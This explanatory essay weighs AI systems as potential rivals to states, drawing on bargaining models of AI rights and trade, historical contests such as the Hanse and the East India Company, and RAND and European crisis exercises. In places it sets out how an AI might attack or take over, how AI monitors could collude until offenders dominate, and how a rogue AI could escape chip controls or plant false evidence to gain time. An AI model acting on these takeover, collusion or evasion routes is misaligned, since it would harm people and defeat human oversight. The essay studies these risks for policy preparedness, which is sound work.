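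Salib and Goldstein think a law against deleting AI systems would be too fragile a remedy. In their example, the law lets people go on exploiting an AI that obeys but makes them treat it better, so the AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking, and people do better by exploiting it than by ignoring it. But if a one-sided attack had originally been worth only 3,999, there would not be enough to share, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to keep exploiting it. The AI would also doubt that people would keep such a law, since everything it gains under the law comes at their expense.

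Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Without a court, each side does better by taking what the other delivers and giving nothing back. A court changes this by making whichever side cheats pay compensation and legal costs.

| What the two sides do | Scores without a court | Scores with a court |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the contract | 3 each | 3 each |
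| One keeps it and the other cheats | 0 for the one who keeps it, 5 for the cheat | 2 each |
| Neither keeps it | 1 each | 1 each |

Three points are trivial beside the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade again and again, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 points. Salib and Goldstein therefore replace the prisoner's dilemma with this game:

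| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by choosing peace if it expects the other to do the same. If either expects an attack, it does best by attacking too, so mutual attack remains possible. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would also help prevent this, by signalling that people intend to cooperate. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game in which people can trust an AI or strike first. That game has a peaceful solution and a violent one, but the peaceful one disappears if the AI has enough to gain from confrontation.

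Peace requires that 1,667 more trades lie ahead at every moment, because an AI that has already made that many can still gain another 5,000 points by attacking. The two sides must also be confident that trade will continue. If each trade has a chance d of being the last, an AI can expect 3/d points from trading, which is only 3,000 when d is 0.1%. Trade beats an attack only if d is below 0.06%. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if a trader discounts heavily enough, even an endless series of trades will be worth less than 5,000 points to it.

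The table also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000 even as trade makes both sides richer. In reality, an attacker would have more to seize from a richer partner.

### When the court is weaker than the defendant

Human courts, backed by the state's police, would enforce contracts like the vaccine deals. Salib and Goldstein accept that no court could enforce a promise not to attack, because a successful attacker would leave no court in which to sue. In their scheme, the value of future deals gives each side a reason to keep the peace.

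As long as the state is stronger, the AI faces the greater risk, because the legislature that grants it property could later tax that property away. Salib and Goldstein answer that foreign companies can't vote either, yet governments rarely tax them out of existence, since those governments want the business to continue.

If the AI becomes stronger than the state, courts can no longer enforce judgments against it, and cheating would again earn 5 points. Trade could still survive if each side refused to deal with a cheat afterwards. An honest trader would keep earning 3 points, while a cheat would get 5 once and then 1 each time. On these scores, an honest trader does at least as well as a cheat if there is at least an even chance of another trade after each one. But this works only while the AI still has a use for what people sell. After that, people can neither punish it nor deter it by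 threatening to stop trading.

Salib and Goldstein think a powerful AI could want human work for a very long time, because of comparative advantage. In their illustration, a tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because her half hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might pay them to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing power for more valuable work.

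An AI short of time could copy itself, so the argument for trade depends on what else is scarce. If AI chips are scarce, people are cheap to employ because they don't need chips to live. If energy is scarce, Salib and Goldstein concede that the AI would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Their argument also excludes systems so strong that they could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein write that if the first systems people consider for rights are of that kind, humanity will die whether or not it grants those rights.

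To stop an AI from becoming that strong with the money it earned, they would attach duties to its rights. It could not buy weapons, could not improve itself without human oversight, and would have to report how it used its computing power. They would also deny it any general right to privacy or to copy itself. As a last resort, people could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. In the two-period example, raising what the AI would lose by fighting from 10 points to more than 20 would make waiting attractive to the state, because the AI would later have to leave the state more than 30 points.

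Mohseni objects that peace may not be enough, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. That can be far less than it had before the two sides met. Suppose the state in the two-period example waits. By the second period, it would expect to gain nothing from war (0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0), so it will accept almost any offer. The two sides avoid war, but the state may be left with hardly any of the prize.

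In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only because its output partly depends on them. If they account for 30% of its output, it will give them at most 30% of the resources. Suppose people need 10% of the resources to keep working and be as well off as they were before AI. A deal that meets their needs is possible at 30%, but not once the AI's dependence falls to 5%. If people could also do damage worth 8% of its output, their leverage would rise to 13%, enough for a deal. But as the AI becomes more productive, the same damage becomes a smaller share of its output.

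Comparative advantage doesn't protect people in this model, because their work must be worth more than their upkeep. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable. If new jobs that need people keep appearing, the trading relationship could last. An AI might also leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted without touching their land or energy. Salib and Goldstein never claimed that trade would restrain the strongest systems, so they and Mohseni disagree mostly about how soon AI systems will stop needing people and how much damage people could still do by then.

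### Fear of being next

Some writers think AI systems would respect people's property even after human work had become worthless. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives the example of Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they don't, mainly because everyone in the other states would then fear being next, and people would stop working and investing.

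On this view, an AI considering robbing people would have to worry about other AI systems robbing it later. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy them, and it might get more that way than by joining a risky revolution. Assadi adds that if AI systems could keep their wages, companies would have to build systems that wanted to pay back the cost of training them, which would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment.

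In another version of the argument, people become something like pensioners. Workers pay taxes to support retired strangers, mostly because paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. AI systems might pay taxes to support people for the same reason, as long as the taxes were not too high.

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reject this reasoning in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of the online supplement to their book. They argue that AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting people's, just as a farmer can take eggs from his hens without alarming the neighbours, who know he treats people differently. AI systems might also be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty, or build a third system that they all trusted. People could not join such arrangements, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy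 design from a fraudulent one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a world in which people own nearly everything to a city whose human residents must by law obey mice. They are confident that such an arrangement would end, though they can't say when.

Assadi doubts that AI systems would settle on a rule that protects only AI property. He argues that neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, and that one side could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. Organisations of very different sophistication also live under the same law today; Amazon, for example, does not rob people who sell ice cream on the beach. Assadi expects AI systems to join mixed human-AI companies gradually, which would make it harder to separate their property from people's. He accepts that the argument fails if a single AI suddenly outgrows everyone else, and puts the chance of runaway self-improvement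 that could cause this at 5–10%.

Assadi's own historical example gives some support to the other side. In the 1830s, the United States took the Cherokees' land and sent them west, despite its treaties with them. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers. Yet white Americans went on buying and selling land with little fear that theirs would be taken next. A society can apparently protect insiders' property while robbing a group it treats as outsiders. The ice-cream seller is safe partly because a state stronger than Amazon protects him.

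Assadi's argument is therefore strongest while people and AI systems own things together and no clear line separates them. It also gives more reason to think that owners would be safe than that states would be. AI systems that valued secure property might still vote, lobby or move their assets to pay as little tax as possible, so people could keep their shares and houses while no government could afford an army.

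### What could hold the stronger side to its word

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft commitment devices, which change the reward for breaking a promise, from hard ones, which remove the option of breaking it. A general who burns his boats, for example, removes the option of retreat. In the two-period example, the AI gains 50 points by breaking its promise of a 70/30 split. Each of the main proposals would have to remove that gain to make the promise binding.

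| Device | What it would have to achieve in the example | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated trade | Make future dealings worth more than 50 points to the AI | The AI no longer needs what people supply |
| Third-party courts | Impose an expected penalty of more than 50 points | The AI can defy or capture the court |
| Verification in hardware | Let the state cut the AI's later chance of winning from 90% to below 40% | The AI obtains chips that nobody monitors |
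| A jointly built enforcer | Impose the penalty, or prevent the attack, against either side | A hidden flaw, or aims of the enforcer's own |

Repeated trade needs no enforcer, but it benefits only people who have something the AI cannot get elsewhere. Mohseni shows that if several groups sell the same thing, the AI can make them compete until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. A government that controls the only advanced chip factories would have leverage. Its citizens, and countries without such factories, would depend on how it used that leverage.

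The less likely a court is to impose a penalty, the less the penalty deters. If the court could punish the AI half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 100 points, which is more than the entire second prize. The court would therefore need something else to take, such as the AI's right to trade or its existing property. Salib and Goldstein's scheme would provide both, but only while the court could still enforce its orders.

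Hardware could make promises less dependent on goodwill. If an AI ran only on the permission-controlled chips that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the state could switch them off when the AI broke its word. But this would bind only the AI. The state could use the same switch to break its own promises, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to escape early. A fairer device might require two keys, one held by a party that neither side controlled.

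It is also much easier to check where a chip is than what the software on it will do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how a country with overwhelming AI could reassure others, lists verifying claims about AI systems as an unsolved problem. A country could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules its models are trained to follow, but current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour.

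The most ambitious proposal is for rivals to jointly build an AI that enforces their agreements. *freeing thucydides* argues that an AI in charge of weapons might be able to guarantee that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can do. Rivals could train it together and inspect its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They would not need perfect proof that it would follow the rules, because the deal would only have to be better than the alternative. The post points out that the American states did something similar when they handed their hard power to a new federal government. However, those states knew roughly what a government was. A reader of the post suggested a worse outcome, in which the growing stakes make uncertainty unbearable and someone attacks before the parties reach a deal.

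*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how a jointly built enforcer could go wrong. In one of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems negotiate an end to the arms race and design a common successor to keep the peace. Both governments accept it. The two systems have made a real deal with each other, but they secretly serve neither government, and the successor later kills nearly everyone. The scenario isn't evidence that this would happen, but it does show a weakness in the proposal, because governments that need AI systems to design and check the enforcer have to trust those systems before they have an enforcer to protect them.

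AI systems may be able to bind themselves to one another in ways that people can't follow. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that make partial commitments early, leave later decisions to a successor, and control whether they learn what the other side has committed to. The ability to make binding promises also makes threats more credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that this ability could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and make commitments impossible to undo if circumstances change. An enforcer that could never break its rules would have to keep applying even a badly drafted one.

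Using AI systems to watch other AI systems would create a further risk. Mohseni considers a population in which well-behaved systems leave 10% of resources to people, while others keep everything. Suppose the monitors come from the same population, would catch 40% of offenders if all the monitors were honest, and take half of what each caught offender has. With honest monitors, the expected penalty is 20%, enough to stop bad behaviour from spreading. But once more than half of the population misbehaves, more than half of the monitors do too, so the expected penalty falls below 10% and the offenders take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, and building any commitment device while people still have the power to halt AI development.

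Acting early would improve the terms states could get, but it might not preserve them as states. *freeing thucydides* predicts that small agreements will grow into a permanent settlement in which a single AI system, or a group acting as one, holds the world's hard power. That enforcer would then have the monopoly of force that Weber used to define the state, even if the governments below it kept their parliaments, schools and taxes. These governments would resemble the American states after federation, except that the members of a federation still supply the people who staff its army. If the AI enforcer needed no human labour and governments could not replace it, they would have given up by treaty the control over force that they had feared losing in a war.

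## How states dealt with earlier rivals

States took control of the use of force in their territories from lords, cities, pirates and trading companies, some of which were once richer than the kings who outlasted them. If states and corporations are artificial agents that preceded AI, as Runciman argues, these contests are evidence about how one kind of artificial agent displaces another.

### Kings and city leagues

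By about 1300, the growth of long-distance trade had produced three new kinds of government in Europe. Kings were building territorial states in France and England, and city-states such as Venice were emerging in northern Italy. In Germany, towns formed leagues to protect themselves from local lords. The most powerful league, the Hanse, had between 160 and 200 member towns. It dominated trade in northern Europe and often fought kingdoms such as Denmark and England. By about 1650, territorial states had prevailed over the leagues and the city-states.

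The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt argues in *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (1994) that territorial states beat their rivals mainly because each had a final authority who could overrule everyone else inside its borders. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, published the same year, he rejects the familiar explanation that these states were larger and better at war.

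A king's authority made it easier to standardise the rules of trade. Medieval France had perhaps 300 mints, and England may have had as many as 25,000 local variations in weights and measures. French kings cut the number of mints to about 30 by the early fourteenth century, partly because a richer kingdom could pay more tax. Nobody in the Hanse had the power to do this. The league expected its Dutch towns to adopt Cologne's measures, for example, but the towns profited from manipulating their own measures and had little reason to comply. Without common standards, merchants relied on family ties. The Hanse banned marriage with outsiders, and a merchant who went into business with an outsider could lose two fingers.

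A king could also make promises on behalf of all his subjects, whereas foreigners never quite knew whom the Hanse spoke for. In 1437 its Prussian towns refused to sign a peace treaty with England, but the league still demanded the treaty's benefits for them. English negotiators later asked for a list of member towns to learn which ships could claim the league's privileges. The Hanse refused, fearing that England would make separate deals with individual towns. When England complained about piracy by members, the league replied that it had no control over them.

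Finally, territorial states could recognise one another as equals, because borders showed where each ruler's authority ended. The Hanse had no borders, and it recruited towns in lands that other rulers claimed. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the league but let Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck take part as separate cities. Military strength can't explain why the princes accepted the cities but not the league, since the three cities were weaker than a league that included them. By then, German princes had been copying the way territorial states were run, and towns were leaving the league for a prince's protection or for independence.

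The Dutch Republic is an awkward case for Spruyt because it had no formal sovereign, yet was one of the leading powers of the seventeenth century. He answers that Amsterdam ran the country in practice, and that the lack of a central government hurt the Dutch in the long run. But the Hanse also had a leading city, Lübeck, and it is hard to say in advance how dominant a city must be to count as a substitute for a king. Spruyt also accepts that other causes contributed to the decline of states' rivals, including new trade routes, better ocean-going ships and, for the Hanse, the migration of herring.

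### War, taxes and the disarming of lords

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave war a much larger role in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A ruler fights rivals in order to enjoy power securely.
2. War costs money, so the ruler taxes the population and borrows from people with capital.
3. Regular taxes and loans require officials, and a ruler who depends on them has an interest in helping the economy grow.
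4. The ruler uses the resulting organisation to disarm competitors at home and fight larger wars abroad.

European kings disarmed their rivals slowly, and without setting out to create national states. They could not govern large populations with their own soldiers alone, so they needed local lords to rule for them, and those same lords could join a rebellion. In the 1620s, Cardinal Richelieu, the French king's chief minister, began destroying the castles of rebel lords and declared that only the crown could use force. This took another half-century to become true in practice. Governments across Europe eventually replaced the lords with their own officials and police.

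Tilly compares this process to a protection racket, using a model by the historian Frederic Lane. If a prince collects £75 million in taxes and spends £50 million on soldiers, who keep foreign enemies out and his subjects obedient, he makes a profit of £25 million. A merchant who pays £10 of these taxes may also gain if foreign competitors pay their own princes £15 for similar protection.

An AI-run force that could do the same job for £20 million could charge £40 million and still profit, while the prince would lose money at any price below £50 million. But the merchant can't just switch suppliers, because the prince has the soldiers. The cheaper force would first have to defeat the prince, buy him out or work for him. If the prince hired it, he would keep the savings, as long as it obeyed him.

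Spruyt doesn't deny that war made governments bigger, but he argues that superiority in war itself needs an explanation, since the city-states had started with plenty of money and men. In the mid-fifteenth century, Venice and its mainland territories had 60% more revenue than France. By some estimates, Genoa could raise an army of 40,000 in 1295, whereas the French standing army numbered about 14,000 a century and a half later. This comparison overstates Genoa's advantage, because a kingdom could raise more than its standing army in an emergency. No single defeat ended the Hanse, and tiny German principalities survived into the nineteenth century.

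Tilly's later work brings the two explanations closer. According to *Millennium of European state formation*, he came to think that the most successful states combined the armed force of a monarchy with the capital of cities, and used that capital productively instead of just draining it. He and Spruyt still disagree about why some kinds of organisation survived and others didn't. Tilly attributes this mostly to war, while Spruyt adds that rulers chose whom to recognise, and that towns and princes left or copied organisations according to how well they seemed to work.

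The two accounts suggest different things to watch for in AI. On Tilly's account, a state is in danger when a rival can pay for more force than the state can. On Spruyt's, the rival must also control its own members and keep its promises to others. A collective of AI copies might be much better than the Hanse at adopting common standards, since a developer can update every copy at once. But it could have the same trouble with treaties, because a government negotiating with it would want to know which copies the agreement covered, and someone could always make more copies.

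States could refuse to recognise such a collective, as the princes did with the Hanse. That might not achieve much against a strong collective. Spruyt concedes that the Hanse would have been difficult to exclude in its prime. Businesses could also move their contracts to AI-run institutions that worked better than the courts, much as towns once moved to the protection of princes. States beat rivals that started out richer, so the money and weapons states have today do not guarantee that they will win again.

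### A company takes over Bengal

Outside Europe, trading companies that also had the powers of governments did better for a long time. Phillips and Sharman (2020) study them in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* and in their book *Outsourcing Empire*. The English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600, was one of the most successful. Its shareholders wanted profits, but it could also wage war, sign treaties with non-European rulers, collect taxes, mint coins and try criminals.

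European governments granted such powers because they wanted the benefits of overseas trade and conquest but couldn't afford to pursue them directly. Phillips and Sharman argue that the companies had three advantages. They provided their own armed protection. They pooled investors' money for the long term, so that one lost ship didn't ruin them. They were better at getting distant employees to work in the company's interest, for example by letting them own shares and trade on their own account. Portugal's officials in Asia, by contrast, served three-year terms and often used them to divert the king's revenue to themselves.

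For most of its first 150 years, the Company was much weaker than the Mughal Empire, which had about 100 million subjects. It attacked the empire in 1686 and lost. The emperor Aurangzeb's forces seized its trading posts and besieged Bombay, and in 1690 the Company had to ask his pardon and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees. An Indian state could then discipline the Company as effectively as Parliament later would.

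The empire broke up in the following decades, and its governors in provinces such as Bengal became rulers in their own right. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 Company troops against the much larger army of Bengal's ruler, the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah. Clive had made a secret agreement with one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, and with bankers who wanted a change of ruler. Much of the nawab's army stood aside, and the Company put Mir Jafar on the throne. It replaced him three years later, and defeated his successor and the Mughal emperor at Buxar in 1764.

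In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Clive expected the Company to keep about £1.65 million a year after expenses. With this income it could pay for a far larger army, which it used to conquer and tax more territory. Historians put the army at roughly 150,000 to 260,000 men soon after 1800, most of them Indian. The Company eventually ruled about a fifth of the world's population, according to Phillips and Sharman.

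The East India Company replaced Bengal's government from within. Bengal still had a nawab, and the Company ruled as the nominal servant of a Mughal emperor who could no longer give it orders. Its weapons and drill mattered, but so did help from people inside the old state. The bankers and Mir Jafar expected to use the Company against their own ruler, but couldn't get rid of it afterwards. An AI company or AI system that wanted power might also begin by helping one faction against another.

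### Parliament takes over the Company

The conquest of Bengal soon caused trouble for the Company in London. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed millions of people in Bengal while the Company went on collecting revenue. In 1772, deep in debt and facing a credit crisis in London, the Company asked the British government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773, limited its dividends until it repaid the loan, and passed the Regulating Act. The Act named a governor-general and a council to run Bengal, set up a royal court in Calcutta, and required the Company's directors to show ministers their letters from India about revenue and war.

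The Company also had political power, including shareholders in Parliament. In 1783 it campaigned against a bill that would have given control of its affairs to commissioners. The bill failed in the House of Lords after George III let it be known that he would treat its supporters as enemies. The India Act of 1784 was milder, but it created a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other royal advisers, that could read the Company's letters and change its orders on war, revenue and government. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments.

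Parliament removed the East India Company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and ended its commercial business in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, which began among the Company's own soldiers, the British government took over the Company's territories and army in 1858. About 10,000 of the Company's European soldiers chose to go home after protesting that they had been transferred without their consent.

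Phillips and Sharman attribute the decline of company-states to their combination of trade and government. Trading posts could make money, but governing millions of people and fighting long wars often cost more than they brought in. The Dutch East India Company was bankrupt by 1800. Meanwhile, European governments learned to do the same work themselves, with salaried officials who had passed competitive exams. An Independent Institute review of their book, *Outsourcing Empire*, adds that new ideas contributed to the decline. Several governments tried to revive the model in the late nineteenth century, but the new companies either collapsed within a few years or survived at a loss.

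These causes explain why the Company became vulnerable, but Parliament was able to act against it because the people and money it depended on were in London. Its directors and many of its shareholders lived there. It borrowed and sold its goods there, and it needed Parliament to renew its charter. Its officers were British subjects, and most of those who made fortunes in India hoped to spend them at home. Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, would have been much harder to prosecute if he had stayed in Calcutta with an army, but he returned to England in 1785 and later spent seven years on trial before the House of Lords, which acquitted him.

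Parliament failed to control its American colonies in the same period. The colonists' leaders, property and militias were in America, and Britain lost the war that began when it tried to discipline them. The colonists also had French help, so distance doesn't fully explain Britain's defeat. But the comparison suggests that Parliament's legal authority would not have been enough to control the East India Company if the Company's leaders had lived in India and paid for everything from Indian taxes.

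Even so, Parliament's control was slow and incomplete. It passed the Regulating Act eight years after the Company won the revenue of Bengal, and the state took over the Company's rule 93 years after that win. A letter to India could take six months, so officials there often acted first and explained themselves later. Parliament condemned schemes of conquest in the 1784 Act, but Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, still conquered large territories, at a cost that alarmed the Company's directors. The state's takeover also did little for the people of Bengal, who remained under foreign rule.

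### Whom a government could reach today

AI companies have no armies and govern no provinces, so they are much weaker rivals to a state than the East India Company was. The Company's history is more useful for showing what a government needs to be able to reach.

| What a government could act on | East India Company | AI company | AI system with no owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in charge | Directors in London and officials who wanted to come home | Directors and staff, if they are in the country | Nobody to arrest |
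| Money | Loans, dividends and sales in London | Bank accounts, investors and customers | Only funds that pass through banks or exchanges the government can control |
| Permission to operate | A charter that Parliament had to renew | Licences, electricity and supplies of chips | Owners of the computers it runs on, if officials can find them |
| Those who carry out orders | Officers with families and pensions in Britain | Employees, and AI models that may or may not obey a new management | Copies of the system and people it pays |

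Most of Parliament's methods still apply to an AI company. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) notes that governments can also break up monopolies, and that companies can resist by lobbying, keeping the details of their models secret or threatening to move abroad. Moving is harder for a company that needs enormous data centres than for one that only needs an office. But a trained model is a file, and someone could quickly copy it to another country.

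The United States, where several leading AI companies are based, is in a position like Parliament's. A country that runs its tax office on a foreign company's models is closer to Bengal. It could refuse to pay or switch suppliers, as Aurangzeb could seize trading posts, but only while it could manage without the company. Singh and Reuel give Singapore as a milder example of dependence. The technology industry produced 17.7% of its GDP in 2024, so the government may be reluctant to regulate firms that could leave.

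Arresting a company's directors would also achieve little if its AI systems no longer obeyed them. Parliament could change who gave the East India Company's orders and expect most of its employees to follow, because they wanted their salaries and pensions. A government that seized an AI company would need the models to accept its officials as their new managers. If they didn't, the officials would hold the directors' positions without controlling the organisation. Present disputes between governments and AI companies don't test this, because the companies' staff can still change or shut down their models.

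An AI system with no owner has more in common with pirates than with the Company. Spruyt, drawing on work by the political scientist Janice Thomson, notes that states long treated piracy as a legitimate policy. They suppressed it gradually, as it became expected that some government would be responsible for every use of force. Pirates needed harbours and buyers for stolen goods. An ownerless AI system would similarly need computers and electricity, and governments could act against whoever supplied them.

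The history of piracy also suggests how this could fail. Tilly describes governments that commissioned privateers to attack their enemies in wartime and had to deal with the same crews as pirates afterwards. A government might similarly shelter an ownerless AI that was damaging a rival, assuming it could shut the AI down later. Because an AI, unlike a pirate crew, could copy itself to other places, a single country that tolerated it could undo the work of many others.

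### What a handful of contests can show

All this history rests on very few cases. Spruyt compares three kinds of organisation on one continent, and Phillips and Sharman rely mainly on four companies. Tilly warns that his essay brings "no evidence worthy of the name", although it draws on his earlier historical work. Historians also know who won before they start looking for reasons. Spruyt tries to avoid this problem by comparing organisations that existed at the same time and by saying what a successful one would have needed. But his criteria, such as a common coinage and uniform laws, are ones a historian who knew the outcome would be likely to choose.

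Which side wins can also depend on the place and period. While kings were defeating their rivals in Europe, the Dutch East India Company was taking ports from the Portuguese state in Asia. An observer in Asia in 1765 might reasonably have concluded that companies governed distant places better than states did. Phillips and Sharman argue that different strengths mattered over long distances, until war became more expensive and states became better at administration. AI could again change which strengths matter, but nobody yet knows whether that would favour states or their rivals.

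The record of earlier contests can settle little about the next one. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another win as (wins + 1) / (contests + 2). If states have beaten leagues, city-states and company-states, the rule gives them a 4/5, or 80%, chance against the next rival. Adding Bengal as a defeat lowers this to 4/6, or about 67%. The rule assumes that the next rival resembles the earlier ones, which all consisted of people. Lords could enjoy life at court, towns could change sides, and the Company's officers wanted to retire to England. States have never faced a rival that could do without people. With no such contests to count, the rule gives 1/2, which is its starting assumption.

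## What crisis exercises show about a government's response

Officials can rehearse a conflict with AI before one happens, usually in a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion in which participants play officials and decide how to respond to an invented emergency. In the simplest form, a facilitator presents a scenario to the people who would have to deal with it and talks them through the decisions. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* describes this form for companies, which might use it to find out who would decide whether to pay a ransom to hackers.

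An exercise can reveal how officials reason and where procedures fail. If nobody in the room knows who has the authority to order a power company to disconnect its network, that gap exists outside the exercise too. But an exercise can't reveal who would win, because the scenario's writers decide what the enemy can do.

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of crisis exercises called Day After AGI. Girven, who works on the series, says its goal is preparedness rather than prediction. He counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours in total. Each run lasts two hours, so that comes to 13 or 14 players a run.

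### An attack without a known attacker

The scenario closest to AI replacing a state from outside is called Robot Insurgency. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, and report on the runs in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025). The players played the principals of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

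Players first learn of a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators establish that AI agents carried out the attack. Nobody controls these agents or knows their goals. They have spread through digital systems worldwide and started to take over factories.

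In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

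The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. A government mobilising against China can hardly ask Chinese officials to help it search the world's networks for a rogue AI.

Some invented numbers illustrate how sure a government might need to be before it acts. Suppose mobilising against China does 10 points of harm if China was responsible, but 100 if an AI was, because the AI spreads while the two powers prepare for war. Cooperating with China does 40 points of harm if China was responsible and 10 if an AI was. If p is the probability that China did it, the average harm is 10p + 100(1 − p) from mobilising and 40p + 10(1 − p) from cooperating. Mobilising is the better choice only if officials are more than 75% sure that China did it. A rogue AI could push them past that point and gain time to spread by planting convincing evidence against China, though the agents in the scenario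 don't try this.

Smith and colleagues also found that uncertainty about further attacks made players favour more aggressive responses. This is worrying because officials are likely to fear another attack most in the first hours, when they know least about who is responsible. Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested better defending critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

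In the scenario in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China stirs up American anger about AI and job losses, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players in this scenario also struggled, across seven runs, to decide in time who was behind events, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart.

### What the players found missing

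In every run of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. Shutting down everything would have done enormous harm, so they needed a list of the most dangerous systems and the infrastructure to unplug first. They had none, and started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies build and run most of the machines, and many robots are imported, so the government would also have needed help from firms abroad. Some players proposed building physical off switches into the machines, though players in two runs worried about security and civil rights.

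The players also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, because they needed to know where it came from, whether the attack was an accident, and how to stop it. Most people who can do this analysis work for AI companies, and the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays Axios reporting from October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and others also rehearse privately for scenarios in which a rogue AI damages banks, telecommunications or power supplies. If companies and officials only rehearse separately, they won't find out how well they work together.

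Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, players in every run of the exercise wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. Players in one run said the AI would probably have compromised the communications officials needed to coordinate any response. The players doubted that officials could shut the agents down, or that the country would keep running if they tried.

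Players also wanted to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis, while getting China's help against the AI. Doing both at once would be difficult, and they recommended setting up a private channel to Beijing in advance.

In the two runs where players discussed the public's role, they could not agree on what to ask of civilians. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a kind of civil defence. Others replied that civilians might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

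### When the government has backed the company

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The exercises were based on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using an invented AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The model had an owner, and the state had helped to pay for it.

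Acting against FlowGPT's developer would have meant admitting that the government had failed and harming a company that ministers had promoted as a national asset. The officials also had no independent way to judge the model's risks, so they had to rely on the developer's account. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. A government can fine FlowGPT's developer or withdraw its funding, but neither measure affects copies of the open-weight model that criminals have already downloaded.

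Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating whether they faced one, and international negotiations were too slow to help. Participants wanted governments to settle these thresholds beforehand and build their own capacity to test models. Shamir and colleagues add that public funding and procurement would give governments leverage to get more information from developers. But funding a developer could also make a government hesitate, since the state's investment was one of the reasons for hesitation in the exercise.

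Because criminals direct the attacks, these exercises are better evidence about a state's dependence on AI companies than about AI as a rival to the state. The officials faced the more familiar problem of trying to govern a technology they had sponsored but could not inspect.

### When the rival is another state

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which the danger is that another country will get AGI first. American intelligence agencies learn that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support.

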